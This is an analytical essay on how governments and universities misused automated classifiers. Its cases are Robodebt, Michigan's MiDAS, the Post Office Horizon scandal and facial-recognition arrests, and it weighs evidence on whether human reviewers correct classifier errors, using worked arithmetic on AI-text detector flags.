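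The figure for Michigan comes from Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the state reviewed some of them and found 93% of those findings wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases from the same period and had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two reviews probably covered different kinds of case, so 93% is not a safe estimate for all 53,633, but a very large share of the findings were wrong either way. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, and the share of honest claimants flagged could have been much smaller.

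Winning an individual case may be less effective at stopping the misuse of a classifier than the misuse of a fixed rule. In 2019 an Australian court declared, in a single case, that averaged income could not establish a debt, which undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone. One false flag from an AI-text detector does not undermine the others, because everyone expects a classifier to make some mistakes. The lessons that still apply to classifiers concern what the organisations did with the output.

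### Adopting a tool on its promised performance

Buyers usually see a tool's performance under better conditions than their own. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* quotes Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project as saying that facial recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos but has not had comparable testing in real use. In an investigation, a detective may have only a blurred frame from a security camera.

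Michigan bought MiDAS for US$47 million. The state's technology department described the system as designed to run efficiently and without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). But Government Technology describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data. The unemployment agency often accused people without all the information it needed. Testing the system's rules on complete records would not have revealed this problem.

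With Robodebt, the government relied on a savings forecast rather than an outside vendor's promise of accuracy. A package of measures, of which Robodebt was the largest, was forecast to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials introduced the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, had expressed reservations about the lack of testing as early as 2014. Once a tool's expected savings are in the budget, managers have a reason to see any check that would reduce those savings as an obstacle.

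The Post Office had warnings too. Errors appeared in its Horizon system as early as 1996, but branches across the country were using it by 1999, according to the law firm Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026).

### Turning the output into the default

Before Robodebt, Australian officials compared tax and welfare records by computer. When the records differed, a compliance officer raised a debt only after checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the tax figure stood unless the recipient disproved it, so the system produced a debt even if no officer checked the discrepancy and the recipient did not respond.

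In Michigan, the software could handle a fraud case from first suspicion to penalty without human involvement. According to the opinion in Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, it flagged the case, generated a questionnaire, applied logic trees, issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money. A person could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, but the process did not require anyone to do so.

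Some police officers have treated a facial recognition match as proof of who committed a crime. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests. Police failed to check alibis in six of the cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three. Some officers described uncorroborated results as a "100% match".

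A match can also contaminate the evidence that should test it. In several cases, police put the matched person's photo in a line-up with photos of people who looked less like the suspect. The witness then picked the person the software had selected for resembling the suspect. The ACLU of Georgia links such line-ups to at least seven wrongful arrests. The witness's identification depends heavily on the match, even though the two appear in the file as independent pieces of evidence.

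### Producing more flags than staff can check

A tool can flag cases much faster than people can investigate them. The Australian department used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Robodebt's first target was 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to review at that rate. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

Compliance officers had been reviewing the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the royal commission thought these reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. Extending the search to hundreds of thousands of weaker cases would therefore tend to lower the share of correct flags, at a time when officers were no longer checking each one.

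A university can work out in advance whether it will have this problem:

time available per flag = staff time ÷ number of flags

An integrity officer with 30 hours a week can spend three hours on each of ten flagged essays. If the detector flags 100, the officer has 18 minutes for each, which is too little time to read several drafts and interview the student. The officer can then investigate ten properly or skim all 100. Raising the detector's threshold or screening fewer essays would reduce the number of flags, but telling the officer to be more careful would not give them more time.

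### Moving the burden of proof to the person flagged

An organisation that cannot check its tool's flags may ask the people it has flagged to check them. Robodebt recipients had to explain earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had closed. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It also added a 10% penalty to debts without establishing that the person had broken any rule.

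Many people never replied to the letters, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some recipients did not understand what they had to do. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76% of those then in the online scheme.

Treating silence as confirmation of a debt is unfair and also a reasoning error. Suppose that 60% of people who owe money fail to reply, and so do 60% of people who owe nothing. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds of a debt. It is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who owe nothing, and the department had not established that.

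Michigan's rules went further by treating claimants who did not return the questionnaire as having committed fraud, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw, although fraud in law requires intent. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's 2014 notices inadequate, which prevented people from appealing in time. At least one claimant lost federal tax refunds for 2012 to 2014 over false findings, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

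People cannot contest evidence they do not know about. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used facial recognition and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about its use, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. If police describe a match to a judge simply as an identification, the judge has no reason to ask how good the photo was. Mitha Nandagopalan of the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who do this are hiding the unreliable step in their investigation.

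### Treating complaints as isolated cases

Each wrong output reaches the organisation as one person's complaint, so somebody has to count the cases together to see a pattern. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 branches used to report a large shortfall each year, but 100 do so after they switch to a new accounting system. About 90 of those shortfalls need a new explanation, and a sudden outbreak of theft is unlikely. An investigator with only one branch's file cannot see this increase and might reasonably suspect the person who runs the branch.

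The Post Office had evidence of a pattern. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and that subpostmasters formed an action group the same year. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls. According to Freeths, the Post Office did not question the millions of pounds that subpostmasters paid to cover the shortfalls, and recorded a profit.

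In Australia, people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obtained better evidence in those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients could not easily use them.

Appeals can also overstate a tool's error rate. In Michigan, the auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived. People with good evidence of their innocence are probably more likely to appeal, so the failure rate for all findings may have been lower. But the result should have prompted the agency to examine a random sample of the findings that were not appealed. A low number of appeals would not have shown that the system worked either, since many of the accused did not receive proper notice.

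### Losing the skill and authority to disagree

Robodebt's designers wanted to remove officials from the process wherever possible. When the online system failed, the department needed large numbers of people again. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the department hired short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise. Many of them had never learned to do the reviews, so the problem differs from the fading of individual skills that Bainbridge described. The effect is similar, though, because the people who have to correct the software lack the skills to do it well.

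An organisation also loses information when it stops checking cases by hand. Officials had learned from the 20,000 annual reviews which discrepancies were real debts. Without such reviews, an agency has no independent results to compare with its software's output. A university would face the same problem if its lecturers always saw the detector's score before reading an essay.

Some staff knew that Robodebt was wrong but could not change it. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked for the welfare agency Centrelink, warned the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* praises her for this. Macdonald reports that other public servants felt silenced, and that some left. According to SBS, an official report on the conduct of those involved found that senior leaders were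 intimidating and that colleagues often saw criticism as a delay to government policy. Robodebt provides stronger evidence that staff lost authority than that their skills declined.

Having people make the decisions again does not help much if they must apply the same rules. After Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, a critic of the agency told Metro Times that staff were still applying many of the abusive standards the computer had used. That is one critic's opinion, but it identifies a weakness in reforms that require only a human signature.

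### Who takes the blame

After an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by the ethnography organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

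The subpostmasters used Horizon every day and had to answer for its accounts, but they could not repair its code. A number of senior people at the Post Office knew about bugs in Horizon and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", in the words of the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). They could have stopped the prosecutions or at least disclosed the bugs.

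The idea fits the wrongful arrests less well. A detective who did not check an alibi could have checked it, so blaming the detective is fair, although a police force that tolerates such investigations shares the blame. As with automation bias, blame is fair only if the person could realistically have found the error and acted on it. A lecturer told to report every flag could not have acted on an error, even if the university's policy says the final judgement is theirs.

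Many people could have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and officials told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme but decided not to question its legal basis in his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested it never had it finalised. These checks failed partly because officials gave misleading answers to the people doing the checking.

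Senior officials did eventually take some of the blame in that case. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* says that 12 current and former officials, including former agency heads, breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. In Michigan, the agency stopped automatic decisions after nearly two years, which shows that its leaders had the power to do it. But Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided appeal court held in 2023 that they need not face a jury over the claimants' lawsuit, even though it sharply criticised the system.

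### Compensation and reform

Correcting these failures has taken much longer than producing them. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved an additional A$475 million for Robodebt's victims, on top of earlier refunds and about A$112 million in 2022. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), or an average of A$3,800 each. Claimants who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

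Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission also reported in 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and found too little admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

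The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear route to review, publishing the rules so that independent experts could examine them, and giving a body the power to audit such systems. It also wanted managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, and the tribunal's successor to publish important rulings. These proposals address how the department had kept complaints separate. But in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

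In Britain, the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025 and found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. According to Lloyd, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims by 30 September 2026. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that Fujitsu's contribution was still unsettled when MPs urged the company to make an immediate interim payment.

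Michigan agreed to reforms in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. Victims of wrongful arrests have had to seek compensation individually. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 settlement of US$200,000 with a sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana. It also lists the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than 16 months in a Missouri jail after a facial-recognition match.

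### What organisations gain from automation

The organisations had real problems to solve. Before MiDAS, mistakes and fraud cost Michigan's unemployment agency about US$260 million as claims surged during the recession that began in 2007, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Staff had failed to catch them. A public agency that ignores such losses fails taxpayers and may have less money for people in need.

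Caseloads can also be very large. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and early December 2022. At one hour each, they would have occupied about 400 full-time staff for the whole period. About 800,000 investigations were still open at the end, and the agency had not made the payments linked to nearly 80% of those. Thoroughly reviewing every flag could therefore leave innocent claimants without money for months.

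Software also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas two officials may decide identical cases differently or favour people like themselves. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the royal commission accepted that automation could make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent when done well. But consistency is valuable only if the rule is sound. Robodebt applied the same bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, while one careless official could have harmed only the people whose cases they handled. A facial-recognition system that is worse at recognising Black faces repeats that bias in every search. Seven of the eight people in the Washington Post's investigation were Black.

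Australia's earlier process combined software with human review. Data-matching chose about 20,000 promising files a year, and an official then found out whether each person owed anything. This process surely missed some overpayments. But if the royal commission was right that those files contained most of the overpaid money, the department could have kept most of the financial benefit of automation while still having officials decide whether someone owed a debt.

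## Whether a human reviewer corrects the classifier's errors

Organisations that use classifiers usually promise that software will only flag cases and a person will decide them, as Australian officials did before Robodebt. This protects people only if reviewers reject wrong flags much more often than correct ones. Some reviewers do, but others accept nearly every flag or reject correct flags along with wrong ones. Some reasons for involving a person also have little to do with accuracy.

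### Four reasons for human review

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving a job. It criticizes policymakers for rarely saying which role they want. Without knowing the intended role, nobody can tell whether the person is doing any good. Four reasons for review matter most to someone a classifier has flagged, and they call for different evidence.

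A reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a student's drafts or spoken explanation of the argument. An organisation can test whether this improves accuracy by comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed decisions are right.

A reviewer can also notice that a case is unusual. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would see that the estimate does not apply. A lecturer might remember that the assignment was to imitate a corporate press release, which would explain the lifeless prose. Such cases are rare, so a reviewer could handle all of them well and barely change the average accuracy. Testing reviewers on a set of unusual cases would measure this ability better.

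Human review can also give people a chance to be heard. Crootof and colleagues see people's ability to tell their own story as central to a legitimate legal system. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Perceived legitimacy is a poor test, though, because a reviewer who changes nothing might still reassure people. A better test is whether the student could speak, before the decision, to someone with the power to change it.

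A person can give reasons for a decision and answer for it, which a program cannot. This supports human review only if the reviewer has enough time, evidence and authority to overrule the program.

A review can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. For example, a second marker who reads essays anonymously may catch many errors without hearing from any students. An interviewer may listen sympathetically to every student but still uphold every flag.

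### The arithmetic of a second look

In the earlier example, a detector flags 990 essays, of which AI wrote 900 and students wrote 90. Suppose a careful reviewer upholds 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones. That leaves 27 wrongful findings instead of 90, but the reviewer also drops 45 real cases. A reviewer who defers to the detector, upholding 99% of the correct flags and 90% of the false ones, leaves 81 wrongful findings and drops 9 real cases.

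The table adds a sceptical reviewer, who upholds 30% of the false flags but only 60% of the correct ones. The last column counts a wrongful finding as 20 times as bad as a missed case.

| What happens to the 990 flags | Wrongful findings | Real cases dropped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university upholds them all | 90 | 0 | 1,800 |
| A deferential reviewer decides | 81 | 9 | 1,629 |
| A careful reviewer decides | 27 | 45 | 585 |
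| A sceptical reviewer decides | 27 | 360 | 900 |
| The university drops them all | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The deferential reviewer does nearly three times as much harm as the careful one, and more than the university would do by ignoring the detector. Even tossing a coin for each case would do less harm (1,350 units). A flag alone gives odds of only 10 to 1, and this weighting requires 20 to 1. The careful reviewer's decision to uphold a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds to about 32 to 1. The deferential reviewer's decision has a ratio of 1.1, which raises them only to 11 to 1.

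Counting all mistakes equally would hide most of this difference. The deferential reviewer makes 90 mistakes, as many as there would be without review, and the careful one makes 72. Correct flags outnumber false ones by ten to one, so a reviewer has ten times as many chances to drop a real case as to clear an innocent student. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore show little benefit from a review that prevents 70% of wrongful findings.

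None of these reviewers can do anything about the 100 AI-written essays that the detector missed, because nobody sends them for review.

### Whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes

The reviewer's error rates have to be measured on flagged essays, because rates from ordinary essays may be misleading. Suppose a university tests a lecturer on both flagged and unflagged essays and finds that the lecturer wrongly suspects 30% of the human-written ones, or 2,700 of the 9,000 in the example. If the lecturer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, they will include about 30% of the 90 false flags, which gives the 27 wrongful findings in the table. But if stiff, predictable prose misleads both the lecturer and the detector, the 2,700 could include all 90. The review would then correct none of the false flags, even though the lecturer's overall error rate was the same.

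A human reviewer is much like a second detector. A reviewer who only rereads the essay is more likely to repeat the detector's mistakes than one who examines drafts. Seeing the detector's score first can also make the reviewer's judgement depend on it, for reasons identified in experiments on automation bias.

Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency allow a rough comparison using real decisions. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the MiDAS system's fraud findings were wrong when nobody reviewed them, compared with 44% when a person did. If both groups of cases had started out alike, the reviewers would have multiplied the odds that a finding was right by about 17, far more than the careful reviewer in the example. That seems implausibly high. The agency did not assign cases to reviewers at random, so they may have received stronger ones. A review process that still leaves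 44% of fraud findings wrong is also very poor.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better than whatever it was compared with.

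People working with an AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07), so the experimenters would on average have got better results by letting the stronger of the two work alone.

The outcome depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

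| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If it is right, that is worrying for universities. Recognising AI writing by eye is more like spotting fake reviews, which people do badly, than identifying birds, so a lecturer who has only the essay to go on may well make a good detector's results worse.

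The average is less discouraging than it looks. The comparison is with whichever party did better in each experiment, which an organisation may not know in advance. When the two are about equally good, picking the higher measured result also tends to exaggerate how good the better one is. Results varied enormously between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The experiments also measured performance in many ways, and few organisations would weigh every kind of mistake as the experimenters did.

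A much larger update nevertheless produced a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a comparison between studies, so it does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The update left out simple classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about people who review a detector's flags.

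### Whether reviewers could learn to do better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the original experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice and made about 30 judgements without finding out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

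Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results according to whether participants received this feedback and whether the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, until they have seen enough outcomes to know when to doubt it.

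Combining feedback with explanations is promising, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 results came from studies with both, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had recorded each judgement. In these, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its performance, but not otherwise.

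If they are right, the experiments underestimate what reviewers could achieve under good conditions. But the typical experiment, which gives reviewers no feedback, may resemble a lecturer's job quite closely, since lecturers rarely find out whether a flag was right.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers who underused a good tool

Reviewers can also fail by giving a machine's assessments too little weight. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists an AI tool trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays. One of the researchers, Alex Moehring, discussed the results with Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But on average, seeing its assessments did not make the radiologists more accurate.

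The average hid two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's assessment made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that nothing was wrong, but less accurate when it was uncertain. This fits poorly with the idea that people add the most value in borderline cases.

Moehring identifies two mistakes the radiologists made. They moved towards the AI's assessment, but less than its accuracy justified, which the researchers call "AI neglect". They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

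A lecturer could easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the detector flags an essay that the lecturer also finds suspiciously smooth, and the lecturer thinks the smoothness triples the odds of AI authorship. If AI wrote 2% of the essays, the flag alone gives a probability of about 65%, and tripling the odds raises this to about 85%. But if the detector flagged the essay because of the same smooth prose, the 65% already reflects that evidence, so tripling the odds counts it again.

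In another experiment by Moehring and colleagues, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when its estimate was 95%. Here they did so mainly because they overestimated the value of their own information. Krass reports Moehring's suggestion that developers train AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using, even if this makes the tools less accurate on their own.

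### Overseers of a discriminatory recommender

Some people hope that a reviewer will correct a machine's bias as well as its random errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, a team that included members of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done on an addition test or how much the applicant had repaid in a lending game.

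Some of the professionals worked alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

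Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They rejected much of its advice but still passed on its bias, so an organisation cannot conclude from frequent overrides that its reviewers are correcting the right errors.

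The incentives did not encourage participants to correct the bias, because following either AI paid better than using their own judgement. This is a limitation of the experiment, but it is also realistic. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission body, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

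*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a smaller experiment, in which 48 people without legal expertise decided imaginary parole cases. Participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when they had AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, so the experiment shows that a fair tool can help a biased person but leaves open whether a person can correct an unfair tool.

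### A success in breast cancer screening

The best evidence that people and a classifier can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

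In the AI group, a commercial system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9 and two read each scan that scored 10, so a person examined every scan.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
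|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* notes that the rate of false positives was no higher.

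The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support did not let more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more cancers between screenings. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. AusDoc's headline implies that AI reduces these cancers, but the trial did not establish this. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since a difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

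MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected. It does show that one radiologist with this AI can usually replace two without it. That is still a gain in an actual screening programme, which few of the laboratory experiments show.

Universities cannot expect the same result just because they also combine software with expert readers. Radiologists are good at reading mammograms, and doctors can follow up a suspicious scan with tests, such as a biopsy, that usually show whether the patient has cancer. Lecturers have no comparable test for a suspicious essay. The trial does suggest that universities could use a detector more modestly, to decide which essays a person should examine more closely.

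### Does a review requirement make bad tools acceptable?

The most influential criticism of human review is that it protects institutions more than the people they judge. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean human review of particular cases. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

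Green argues that people mostly cannot carry out the review these policies require. London police officers judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. He thinks making the review "meaningful" does not solve the problem, because explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and training does not eliminate automation bias.

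His second argument is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool seem acceptable. Suppose, in the example of the 990 flags, that a university refuses to punish anyone on a detector's flag alone, so it drops all 990 cases. If it then appoints the deferential reviewer and feels able to act on the flags, wrongful findings rise from zero to 81, and total harm rises from 900 units to 1,629. The reviewer corrects nine errors, but the university would not have made the other 81 without a reviewer.

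Green finds the same false reassurance in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult one that must not change any. A university makes the same mistake if it says that a detector's score informs its decisions but never affects them.

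Human review also shifts blame onto front-line staff. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigation and said that the software had not failed. Green thinks that the leaders who chose the software and the companies that sold it bore more of the responsibility than the detectives.

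He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, show evidence that their proposed form of review works, and get public approval before using it. He does not want to leave the decisions to machines. He argues that if people would not trust an algorithm without constant correction, the agency should improve it or abandon it.

The evidence suggests that reviewers often fail and that an agency should not assume its own will succeed. Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers, though. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the 2024 meta-analysis found gains where people outperformed the algorithm. Even so, the frequency of failure is enough to support Green's demand for evidence in advance.

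Green's argument about legitimacy also depends on what an agency would do without a review requirement. The requirement does harm if the agency would otherwise abandon the tool, but even a weak review may help a little if the agency would otherwise let the software decide, as Michigan did. Green gives good examples of officials who defend controversial tools by pointing to human discretion, but these examples do not show how often officials would otherwise have abandoned the tools.

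Others accept much of the criticism but still want a person involved. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that human oversight remains a necessary safeguard even though current ideas about it rest on problematic assumptions about human judgement. Green judges reviewers mainly on whether they improve outcomes, which gives less weight to the other reasons for having them. For example, a student may have a right to be heard even if hearings do not make a university's decisions more accurate overall.

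### When the classifier is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer can improve the results of a classifier that is much more accurate than they are. If the careful reviewer in the example judged all 10,000 essays alone, with the same error rates, they would wrongly suspect 2,700 honest students and miss 50 real cases. The detector wrongly flags 90 students and misses 100 cases. But when the reviewer checks the detector's flags, wrongful findings fall from 90 to 27, as long as the two make different mistakes.

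In the arithmetic, adding a less accurate reviewer improved the results, whereas in the meta-analyses, adding a weaker human usually made a stronger AI's results worse. The difference lies partly in how the two judgements are combined. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice and could give it too much weight or too little. In the arithmetic, the reviewer judges independently, and a finding requires both the flag and the reviewer's agreement. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. So a less accurate reviewer is still worth having if the organisation can design the review to keep their judgement independent.

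The rule also limits the harm a reviewer can do. A reviewer who can only drop flags cannot cause a wrongful finding against someone the detector did not flag. They can reduce accuracy only by dismissing real cases, which many universities would consider the less serious error.

The accuracy argument fails when the reviewer has only the evidence that the classifier used, makes similar mistakes and is worse at the task. In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) proposes that people in such situations commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow the AI least when its advice would help them most. By contrast, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

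They could both be right about different kinds of ambiguity. A radiologist who looks again at a hard-to-read scan may have little to add to a better AI. If a loan applicant's income is irregular because of a recent illness, however, a loan officer can ask about it and learn something that was not in the data. Himmelreich's proposal is reasonable for the scan, provided someone has shown that the AI is better on difficult cases and not just on average. A loan officer who followed it would miss useful evidence.

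A disputed essay is usually more like the loan, because the student can supply new evidence. The detector's accuracy on the text gives a lecturer good reason not to overrule it on style alone, but the lecturer should still consider convincing drafts.

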